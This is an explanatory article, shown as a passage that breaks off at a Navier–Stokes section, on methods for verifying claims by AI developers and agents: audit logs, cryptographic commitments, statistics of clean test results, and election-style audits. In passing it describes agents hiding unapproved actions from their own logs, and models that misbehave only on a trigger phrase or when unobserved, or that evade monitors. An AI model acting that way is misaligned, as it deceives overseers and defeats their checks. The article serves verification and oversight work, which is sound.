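# How AI developers and AI systems can prove honest behavior

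## Showing compliance as opposed to not being caught

AI developers make claims about their systems and their own conduct, for example that a model passed a safety test, that a customer's data stayed private, or that an agent (an AI system that takes actions such as sending emails) followed its instructions. Outsiders can rarely look inside the company to check. Methods drawn largely from cryptography, computer security and auditing let a developer or an AI system give outsiders positive evidence that such a claim is true. The *prover* makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and the *verifier* checks it, ideally without having to trust the prover.

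*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) considers an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them out. The firm states that "a person approves every external email" the agent sends. If the firm knows of no email that left without approval, that is weak evidence for the claim, because the firm would also know of none if nobody had looked, or if the agent kept the only record and left the unapproved emails out of it. The strength of the evidence depends on the detection probability, the chance that a check would have found a violation if there had been one.

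Better evidence comes from comparing records that different parties write. At Zhao's firm, the agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs each permission it issues, called a grant, and who approved it, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. Together, these records show that one email in March 2026 complied. The agent's log cites a grant, the server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment.

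Another email went to a press address two days later. The agent's chat window had logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the server's log holds no grant for the email. The firm might cite the confirmation in good faith, but the agent's own software wrote it, and it is not the approval that the firm's policy requires. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. In a storage migration, the firm lost the hour of the server's log that would cover a third email, and no surviving record shows a grant for it. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable", since a grant may have existed and its record been lost.

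One bad email refutes the claim, but proving it requires showing that every email was good. Zhao gives a short proof that the agent's log alone can never prove the claim. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends *c* without a grant and omits it from the log. The log is identical in both versions, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. The gateway's log distinguishes the two versions because it has an entry for *c* in the second.

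The firm's sentence also needs rewriting before anyone can check it. Zhao, borrowing from the conditions that accountants set before they accept an assurance engagement, requires four things in advance:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records, obtainable from named writers
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Zhao's rewritten claim is that every March email in which the agent sent an attachment to an outside address met version 3 of a named policy. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the email goes out. The claim is weaker than the original because it excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch. Even complete records would not show what the approver understood. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging, but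 Zhao points out that it does not specify which records settle a given claim.

### Four kinds of claim

Evidence that settles one claim can be useless for another, so it helps to sort claims by their subject.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What someone said, and when | "Our model made this forecast before the event" | A fingerprint of the forecast that someone else held before the event |
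| What a system did | "The agent sent this email with approval" | Records of the action from a writer outside the agent's control |
| Which program ran | "Customers are using the model we tested" | A signed report from the hardware, or a repeat of the computation |
| What did not happen | "We trained no other model" | Records that would have shown the event, and grounds for thinking that they cover everything |

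Many claims that matter in practice are partly about what happened and partly about what did not. "A person approves every external email" means that people approved emails and, because of the word "every", that no email left without approval. Similarly, "every external action is logged", one of six common claims that Zhao examines, means that no external action went unlogged. Another of the six, "the deployed agent is the one we documented", is about which program ran. To settle it, an auditor needs identifiers for the model, its tools and its controls (such as an approval step), taken from the record of an actual run. A configuration file is not enough, because it shows only what an agent could do.

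Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to prove, because no single document can show this. The claim "Our agent is safe" is even weaker. It doesn't name a policy, period or record, so an auditor can reject it without reading any logs.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every method for supporting these claims.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can recompute a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A verifier who received a file's hash last month can therefore confirm that the file presented today is the same file. In the email case, the gateway hashes each attachment it delivers. An auditor can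 then check that the delivered document matches the approved one by comparing their hashes, without reading either document. This comparison doesn't show whether the document's contents are true.

A *digital signature* ties a record to whoever holds a key. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. To sign, the signer's software hashes the record and combines the hash with the private key. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the public key. The check succeeds only if the record is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching private key. Suppose the authorization server signs a grant that lets the agent email the firm's lawyer. If the agent changes the address to a journalist's, the check fails. But the check can also succeed when the record is untrue or was signed with a stolen key. A signature on the chat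 window's confirmation would have shown only that the chat software produced the message.

A *Merkle tree* extends the fingerprint from one file to a whole collection. Take four delivery records, R1 to R4, and let "+" mean joining two values end to end:

```
H1 = hash(R1)   H2 = hash(R2)   H3 = hash(R3)   H4 = hash(R4)
H12  = hash(H1 + H2)            H34 = hash(H3 + H4)
Root = hash(H12 + H34)
```

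The gateway gives the root to an auditor. If someone later alters R3, this changes H3, H34, and the root, so the altered collection no longer matches the root the auditor holds. The tree also allows short proofs that a record belongs to the collection. For R3, the prover provides the record, its position, and the hashes H4 and H12. The verifier computes H3 from the record, H34 from H3 and H4, and the root from H12 and H34, then compares the result with the root received earlier. The verifier never sees the other three records. Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof, so a collection of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

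Working systems mark records and pairs of hashes differently so that one can't be passed off as the other. For example, the docs.rs documentation for checking entries in Rekor, a public log of software signatures, specifies adding a byte of value 0 in front of each record and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without those bytes, a dishonest prover could present the pair "H1 + H2" as a single record. Its hash would be H12, so the same root would fit two different collections.

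The root fixes what is in the tree, but it does not prove that every email was entered, which is the separate problem of completeness.

### Origins in AI governance

The tools are decades old, but their place in AI governance owes much to a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 and the report that grew out of it, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020). By then, more than 80 AI organizations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published ethical principles. The principles were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers instead make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and for which people can bring evidence and arguments. The evidence had to make a claim more or less likely, but did not have to settle it with mathematical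 certainty.

The report by Brundage and colleagues makes ten recommendations for producing such evidence, grouped into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional mechanisms are third-party audits, red teaming (organized attempts to find a system's flaws), payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails, research into how models reach their outputs, and machine learning techniques that protect private data. The hardware mechanisms are security features in AI chips, precise accounting of computing power, and more computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot test the claims of large companies.

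These mechanisms depend on one another. An auditor needs audit trails to read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor with good records of computing power might notice that a company had more of it available than it reported using on a project, and so uncover undeclared work. They also saw that incident reporting has the same gap as the email claim. A company that regularly publishes its incidents shows that it finds and admits some of them, but it would need another mechanism to show that it published them all.

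Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that verifiable claims would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly. Customers and policymakers may never ask for the evidence. People harmed by a system may lack the power to force a correction even after someone proves a claim false. And the broad claims that matter more to the public, such as that a system is safe in general, are much harder to verify than narrow ones, such as its score on one safety metric.

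### How much of what developers publish can outsiders check?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that outsiders can verify little of what AI developers claim. In one, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tested whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only the information released alongside them. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents and other artifacts by 12 model creators, and graded each on a purpose-built six-field rubric for whether someone else could reproduce it. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main failings were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the evaluation. Chaudhury presents this small audit as a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 13% to 33%.

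Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project that began at Stanford University. Mahule graded them on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The top grade, "well-supported", went to 38.1% of the claims (interval 33.5% to 42.8%), while 20.1% were unsubstantiated and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. This is consistent with broad claims being harder to verify, but safety claims may also be documented less carefully.

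The two headline figures measure different things in different samples, so they do not form a trend. Chaudhury tests whether an outsider could verify the claim from what the developer released, while Mahule assesses how well the claim is supported. The studies show that a reader of these documents often has to take the developer's word, but not that the remaining claims are false.

The largest developers publish much longer documents, called system cards, which have the same problem. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable in the public version of the model.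 The analysts found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about comparisons with competitors' models.

Missing detail can change what a published score means. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped build to test whether a detector can spot AI agents with more permissions than their task needs. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, while a rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601. Across the six data sources, the first set's scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A developer who published only the overall score would be telling the truth, but a buyer would learn very little from it.

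Fuller disclosure would fix vague wording and half-described tests. Access is a harder problem because companies have reasons, some of them good, to keep their systems closed. *Don't Trust the Process* lists trade secrets, privacy and security as the usual reasons, and warns that restricting access also makes it easier for a developer to misrepresent a system. One option is to give access to a few trusted people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, so that companies no longer grade "their own homework". Another option is to build evidence that a verifier can check without seeing the secrets, much as a Merkle proof reveals one record and hides the rest. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organizations, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for a meeting on this approach,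 described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

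## When finding nothing is evidence that there is nothing

In most checks of an AI system, the verifier finds nothing wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how reassuring this result should be, based on the probability of detecting a problem if there is one.

### What a clean result is worth

Let *m* be the verifier's estimate, before the check, of the probability that the system misbehaved, and let *d* be the detection probability. Assume for now that the check never raises a false alarm. A clean result can arise because the system misbehaved and the check missed it, which has probability *m*(1 − *d*), or because the system behaved, which has probability 1 − *m*. The probability of misbehavior that remains after a clean result is the share of clean results that are misses:

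```
m(1 − d) / [ m(1 − d) + (1 − m) ]
```

Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance of misbehavior. If the check catches misbehavior 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. If the check catches it only 10% of the time, a clean result barely lowers the chance, to 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%. The starting estimate matters too, since a verifier who starts at 50% and uses the better check also ends up at 9.1%.

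False alarms make a clean result weaker evidence of honesty. A check that flagged half of all systems at random would catch half of the misbehaving ones, but its clean results would be no evidence of honesty, because honest systems would pass no more often than misbehaving ones.

The philosopher Elliott Sober similarly assesses absence of evidence by comparing how probable an observation is under each of two hypotheses. Suppose someone trawls a lake and catches only fish longer than ten inches. If the net's holes let shorter fish through, the catch would look the same whether or not the lake had shorter fish, so it is not evidence either way.

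Sober's main example is the fossil record. If two species share an ancestor, forms intermediate between them must once have lived. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such forms had a 10% chance of existing even without a shared ancestor, and that paleontologists have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of a form that existed. Finding one is then ten times as probable with a shared ancestor as without (1% versus 0.1%). Finding none is almost equally probable either way (99% versus 99.9%), so it is only very slight evidence against a shared ancestor.

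Tests of AI systems are lopsided in the same way. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a model may fail only because the testers prompted or equipped it badly. In one early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn them out fully. The value of *d* in the formula is therefore unknown for these tests.

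Testers can estimate *d* for some kinds of misbehavior by planting known examples and counting how many the check finds. The estimate holds only for misbehavior that resembles the planted examples.

### No failures in *n* trials

Even if a check catches every failure, a limited number of clean trials is consistent with a range of failure rates. If a system fails at rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The approximation is good when *n* is above 30.

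*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%. The rule accounts only for the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends also asking how thoroughly and for how long a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that "no serious adverse effects were seen".

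For an AI system, 300 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such rates by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At ten million uses a day, a rate just under 1% means nearly 100,000 failures a day. A developer would need 30 million clean trials to show by the same rule that the system fails less than once a day on average.

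The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without a failure at most about 5% of the time. To turn this into a probability about a particular system, analysts need a starting estimate, or *prior*, as in Bayes' rule. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the data contain no failures. A prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a forecast of about 33,000 failures a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for analysts who want to assume little, gives about 17,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts put what they know into the prior, since "it is better to be candid than conservative".

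Tests with realistic prompts can still miss rare misbehavior. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it will receive in use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the estimate loses precision once the behavior is rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a supposedly safe model rarely produced harmful outputs but would still produce them at the scale of real deployment. Its method estimates the probability of such outputs more efficiently by constructing an unsafe version of the model. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to recognize harm, and a capable enough misaligned model might evade that detection.

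### Testing whether a capability is absent

Developers often claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this claim as a one-sided statistical test. The tester first sets a threshold, the success rate at which the capability would matter. The tester then assumes that the model succeeds at least that often, and may conclude that its success rate is lower only if it does too badly on the test for that assumption to be plausible.

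With a threshold of a 1% success rate and a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent, 299 attempts without a success are enough. Fifty attempts are not enough, even if all of them fail, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 in 61% of cases.

A test can also be too small to reliably show that a model is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, well under the threshold, would still succeed at least once in 26% of tests with 299 attempts, and the tester could not then declare the capability absent. The chance of reaching the right conclusion, here 74%, is the test's *power*. A test that allows one success has a power of 92% but needs 473 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact power curves for such tests and apply them to published evaluations. Several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied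 by the accompanying policy claims. Those models may well lack the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to establish it.

A sequential test can reduce the number of attempts. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's version, the tester keeps a running score of how much better a low success rate explains the results than the threshold rate does. Suppose the low rate is 0.1% and the threshold is 1%. The score starts at 1, each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. For a 5% error rate and 90% power, the tester declares the capability absent if the score reaches 18 and stops without that conclusion if it falls to about 0.1. If the model never succeeds, the test ends after 320 attempts, compared with 473 for the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability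 is absent.

Testing for several capabilities increases the number of attempts needed for each, since each test is another chance to be wrong. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, each requires 528 attempts without a success instead of 299.

These tests require the tester to know what to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. A naturalist faces a similar problem when estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

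Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which an AI judge had found failures in 538 categories. Drawing sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average to bring the bound below 10%. By the rule of three, about 30 sessions would have been enough if none had contained a failure, but new kinds of failure kept appearing. When they used a cheap automated labeler for most sessions, only 896 needed a reliable label, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943 because the method has to allow for the labeler's mistakes.

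### Spot checks of records

Similar arithmetic applies to an auditor who samples records, such as the email deliveries at Zhao's invented firm. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the records are false, that the auditor picks *k* of them at random, and that inspecting a false record always exposes it. Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* picks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

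```
1 − (1 − f)^k
```

For a collection of a million records and 300 checks, the formula gives:

| False records in the million | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 3% |
| 1 | 0.03% |

If only one of a million records is false, an auditor would have to inspect 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A clean sample can therefore show that false records are rare, but not that there are none. This matters for a claim like "a person approves every external email", because a single unapproved email can leak a customer's data.

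Imperfect inspection lowers these figures further. If the auditor recognizes only half of the false records in the sample, *f* in the formula becomes *f*/2, and the 95% in the table drops to 78%.

### How an adversary breaks independence

All these calculations multiply the probabilities of separate trials, which is valid only if the trials are independent. An adversary can make them dependent, so that tests that miss the misbehavior once will miss it every time. For example, a system might misbehave only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt, or only when it judges that nobody is testing it, which requires evaluation awareness.

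Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a system misbehaves. The verifier also thinks that a misbehaving system has a 50% chance of passing every test, and that otherwise each test has an independent 90% chance of catching it. One clean test lowers the probability of misbehavior to 5.8%. A million more clean tests lower it only to 5.3%, because they rule out only misbehavior that tests can reveal. To lower it further, the verifier needs a different kind of check.

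*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how a hidden common cause can mislead testers who break a long task into steps. If an agent succeeds at each step of a two-step task 1% of the time, and the successes are independent, it completes the whole task 0.01% of the time. But if it succeeds at both steps whenever some hidden condition holds, and that condition holds in 1% of cases, it completes the task 1% of the time, a hundred times as often. Testing each step separately gives a success rate of 1% in both situations.

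The strength of this evidence also depends on whether an attacker keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of a task's four stages. They estimated how many single-stage attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the 40 failures support a limit of 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both limits hold only if the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, which the evaluation can't confirm.

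Testing also loses its value if the system changes between trials. Li and colleagues call bounding the next trial's failure rate "hopeless" if that rate can change arbitrarily, because testers could then learn nothing about future trials from past ones. Their method avoids this problem because the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers discover more kinds. The method assumes that the developer tests one fixed system on tasks drawn from its intended use, or from a different mix whose relation to that use is known.

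### Conditions for a strong inference

A clean result is strong evidence that there was no misbehavior, or very little, if the check meets five conditions:

- The claim defines what counts as misbehavior, in which system and over what period.
- Every relevant action or record could have come up in the check, including any that the agent left out of its own log.
- The verifier knows the detection probability, at least roughly.
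- The prover can't predict the sample.
- The verifier fixed the rule for reaching a verdict in advance.

The sample has to be unpredictable because a prover who knew which records the auditor would pick could correct only those. The prover should therefore finalize the records before anyone draws the sample, and neither side should be able to influence the draw. Pennsylvania election officials use dice for the draw. After the 2022 midterms, they rolled ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number that determined which batches of ballots counties had to retrieve for an audit, as Walker (2026) recounts in *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*.

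A rule fixed in advance prevents the prover from repeating a test until it comes out well. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. A developer who ran 20 such tests would have a 63% chance of passing at least one, and could publish only that result. The published numbers would be accurate, but they would not justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Deciding when to stop by looking at the results also invalidates the confidence level, unless the method accounts for it, as sequential tests do.

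### Audits that look for evidence of a correct result

A *risk-limiting audit* puts the burden of proof on the reported election result. Officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with that result. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) defines the audit as one that has at least a preset chance, for example 95%, of leading to a correction if the reported winner is wrong, and that never changes the outcome if the reported winner is right. All 50 US states audit their elections in some form, and seven of them required a risk-limiting audit as of August 2026, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

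The audit starts from the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win, and officials keep drawing ballots until they can reject it. A simple version for two candidates uses the same kind of running score as the sequential test for absent capabilities. If the reported winner got 60% of the vote, each sampled ballot for that candidate multiplies the score by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The audit stops when the score reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the reported winner did not win. If the reported result is accurate, this typically takes about 150 ballots, however many people voted. With a reported share of 51%, it takes about 15,000 ballots.

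If the evidence never becomes strong enough, officials count all the ballots by hand. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that officials generally may not change a result on statistical grounds alone, and that doing so could overturn a correct result. The full count also removes the incentive to run a weak check, because a small sample that turns up nothing leads to more counting. An underpowered AI evaluation that turns up nothing can instead end in a claim that the model is safe.

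These audits depend on the paper ballots being intact. Bernhard and colleagues point out that a risk-limiting audit generally can't detect whether someone has added, removed or altered ballots, so a separate audit should first check how officials stored and tracked the ballots. In the 2016 presidential election, about three quarters of American voters used systems that produced paper records, but no state had adequate rules for preserving them.

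Elections are also easier to check by sampling than many claims about AI, because a false result usually requires many wrong votes, which a sample is likely to reveal, and a few mistakes don't change who won. Focal News (2026), in *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, reported a hand count of more than a million ballots. A 99.98% match is enough to confirm a winner with a comfortable lead, but it would refute the claim that a person approved every email. To use the election method, a developer would have to make a claim that tolerates some errors, such as that a person approved at least 99% of external emails, and agree beforehand to a full review if the sample was inconclusive.

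## Committing to an output and proving when it existed

A forecaster may want to fix a prediction today without influencing the event, and a security team may want credit for finding a software flaw without telling attackers about it. Both can use a *commitment*. The prover publishes a value that fixes a hidden message, and later reveals the message so that others can check that it is the original.

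### How a hash commitment works

Suppose a forecaster wants to commit to the answer "yes".

1. The forecaster's computer generates a *salt*, a random value of, say, 128 bits.
2. It joins the salt to the message and hashes the result.
3. The forecaster publishes the hash and keeps the salt and the message secret.
4. After the event, the forecaster publishes both.
5. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the published hash.

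A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the message from the published value, and *binding*, meaning the forecaster cannot find a different message that fits the same value. A hash commitment has both properties against anyone with realistic computing power.

The salt keeps the message hidden until the commitment is opened. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but without a salt a reader could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. If the message were a single English word, a laptop could find it by hashing a whole dictionary in about a second. With a 128-bit salt, the reader would have to try every possible salt for each word, which would take about 10^19 years per word at a trillion hashes a second. Each commitment needs a new salt, because opening a commitment reveals its salt.

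Binding depends on the hash function and on how the prover joins the salt and the message. In 2011 a user of the forum LessWrong sealed a prediction with SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Someone with such a pair could publish the hash and later reveal whichever file turned out better. Nobody has produced such a pair for SHA-256. The joining matters because the string "4c1eunsafe" could be the salt "4c1e" with the message "unsafe", or the salt "4c1eun" with the message "safe". A fixed salt length removes the ambiguity.

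George, a pseudonymous developer who built a web app for sealed predictions, separates the parts with colons before hashing them with SHA-256. The app also stores an encrypted copy of each prediction and automatically publishes the text on a date the user chose. Encryption alone would hide the prediction but might not commit the user to it, because George chose AES-GCM, which allows someone to construct a file that decrypts to different contents under two different keys. The separate hash prevents the user from switching predictions this way.

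### Attaching a date

A hash doesn't show when it was made. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for flaws found in other people's software. Until it has notified a program's maintainers, it publishes only the hash and a "date committed". That date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that the date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the date when someone independent of Anthropic first saw the hash.

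Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the research company Bellcore, worked on this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). In their scheme, an author sends a document's hash to a timestamping service, which returns a signed certificate with the date. The service never sees the document. To stop the service from backdating certificates, Haber and Stornetta linked each one to those before it. In simplified form:

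```
link 1 = hash(request 1)
link 2 = hash(link 1 + request 2)
link 3 = hash(link 2 + request 3)
```

To insert a document between requests 1 and 2, the service would have to change link 2 and every later link, but other clients already hold certificates containing the old links. From 1995, Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, also printed a summary hash every week in the small ads of *The New York Times*, so backdating a document would also have meant altering the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

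RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, describes a simpler service. The prover sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. A verifier needs only the authority's public key to check the signature. The specification doesn't require linking, so the verifier has to trust the authority to keep its clock accurate and its private key secure. Anyone who stole the key could sign a timestamp with any date. Getting timestamps from two unrelated authorities reduces this risk.

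A prover can also put the hash in a transaction on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, a ledger that thousands of computers copy. Roughly every ten minutes, the network adds a block of transactions that includes the previous block's hash and the solution to a problem that takes a lot of computation. To backdate an entry, an attacker would have to redo that computation for the entry's block and all later ones, and overtake the rest of the network. Timestamping services often collect many hashes in a Merkle tree and put only the root on the blockchain, which makes each timestamp very cheap. The dates are imprecise because the network accepts blocks whose stated time is wrong by an hour or more.

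All of these methods show that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was new then, since anyone can timestamp a ten-year-old file today. To show that a file is no older than a certain date, the prover includes a value that nobody could have predicted before that date. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, has run a public beacon that issues 512 random bits every minute. A file containing the noon value must date from noon or later, and a timestamp from 12:05 narrows its creation to those five minutes.

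This works only for the parts of the file that depend on the random value, because a prover could add today's value to an old text. To show that a safety test took place after a certain date, a developer could use the value to pick questions from a pool too large to answer in advance. The model's answers could not then be older than the value.

A timestamp also doesn't prove who wrote a file, since anyone with a copy can timestamp it. Copying is a particular problem in *commit-reveal*, in which all participants publish commitments before a deadline and open them afterwards. A participant could publish a rival's hash as their own, wait for the rival to open it, and then reveal the same salt and message. The rules can prevent this by requiring each participant to include their own name in the message before hashing it.

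### Selective revealing

The main weakness of commitments is that the prover chooses which ones to open. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Someone can commit to each set separately, wait for the results, and open only the one that is completely right. The hash will match and the timestamp will be genuine. One random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but committing to every set guarantees one. A developer who runs 20 safety tests and publishes only the best result creates the same problem.

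One remedy is a public register of all commitments, so that a verifier can see the other 1,023. The forecaster has to name the register in advance, or they could put the spare commitments somewhere else. The register must also require forecasters to reveal everything in a commitment when they open it. Otherwise a forecaster could put all 1,024 answer sheets in one Merkle tree, register only the root, which would appear as a single commitment, and later open one sheet with a proof of ten hashes.

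Another remedy is to allow each person a fixed number of commitments. This requires checking identities, because a forecaster with 1,024 accounts could seal a different answer sheet under each.

The organizers can also count every unopened commitment as a failure. The forecaster who opened one perfect sheet would then have one success in 1,024. Opening the rest would not help much, because the full set answers "yes" and "no" equally often on each question, so its sheets average five right answers out of ten. The rule has to apply even to people who lose their salts, because a verifier can't tell whether someone has lost a salt or is hiding a wrong prediction. Once all the forecasts are open, a scoring rule can measure how good they were.

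George's app does not let users delete sealed claims, so that they can't make many similar claims and remove the wrong ones. The app also opens claims itself, so users can't withhold them. But users have to trust George, who has the access to decrypt their claims early.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can do mathematical research. They published ten questions from their own work, along with encrypted answers that they planned to release about a week later, on February 13. Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The AI systems could search the internet freely, so the answers had to stay secret until the test was over.

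Encryption could not protect what the authors typed into AI systems. When they tested questions on Google and OpenAI models beforehand, they turned off data sharing for training, but noted that Google would still keep the data for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Anyone could enter the February round with any system. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the organizers did not officially verify the results, and that nobody could independently check that the systems had worked without human help. In OpenAI's attempt, the company did not give its model proof strategies, but experts reviewed the outputs and staff asked the model to expand some answers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

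Better use of commitments would not have solved this. An entrant who committed to a proof before February 13 could show that it did not come from the published answers, but the hash would be equally valid if a person had written the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants to share complete transcripts of their work with the AI systems. Transcripts are better evidence of who did what, but the entrants produced them and could have shared only one of several attempts.

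For the June round, the organizers ran the systems themselves. They gave ten new problems to four systems, allowed no human help, and had 30 mathematicians check the answers. The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six. It used a panel of chatbots from three companies to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. The drawback was that the organizers admitted only publicly available systems. That excluded Google's specialized mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the scores did not measure what the strongest systems of the time could do.

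Castelvecchi also reported that several of the AI answers to one problem copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper without citing it. The mathematicians could spot this because the paper was public. Three months later, a dispute broke out over whether an AI system had benefited from work that was not public.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof, found by a group of about 10,000 AI agents, that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

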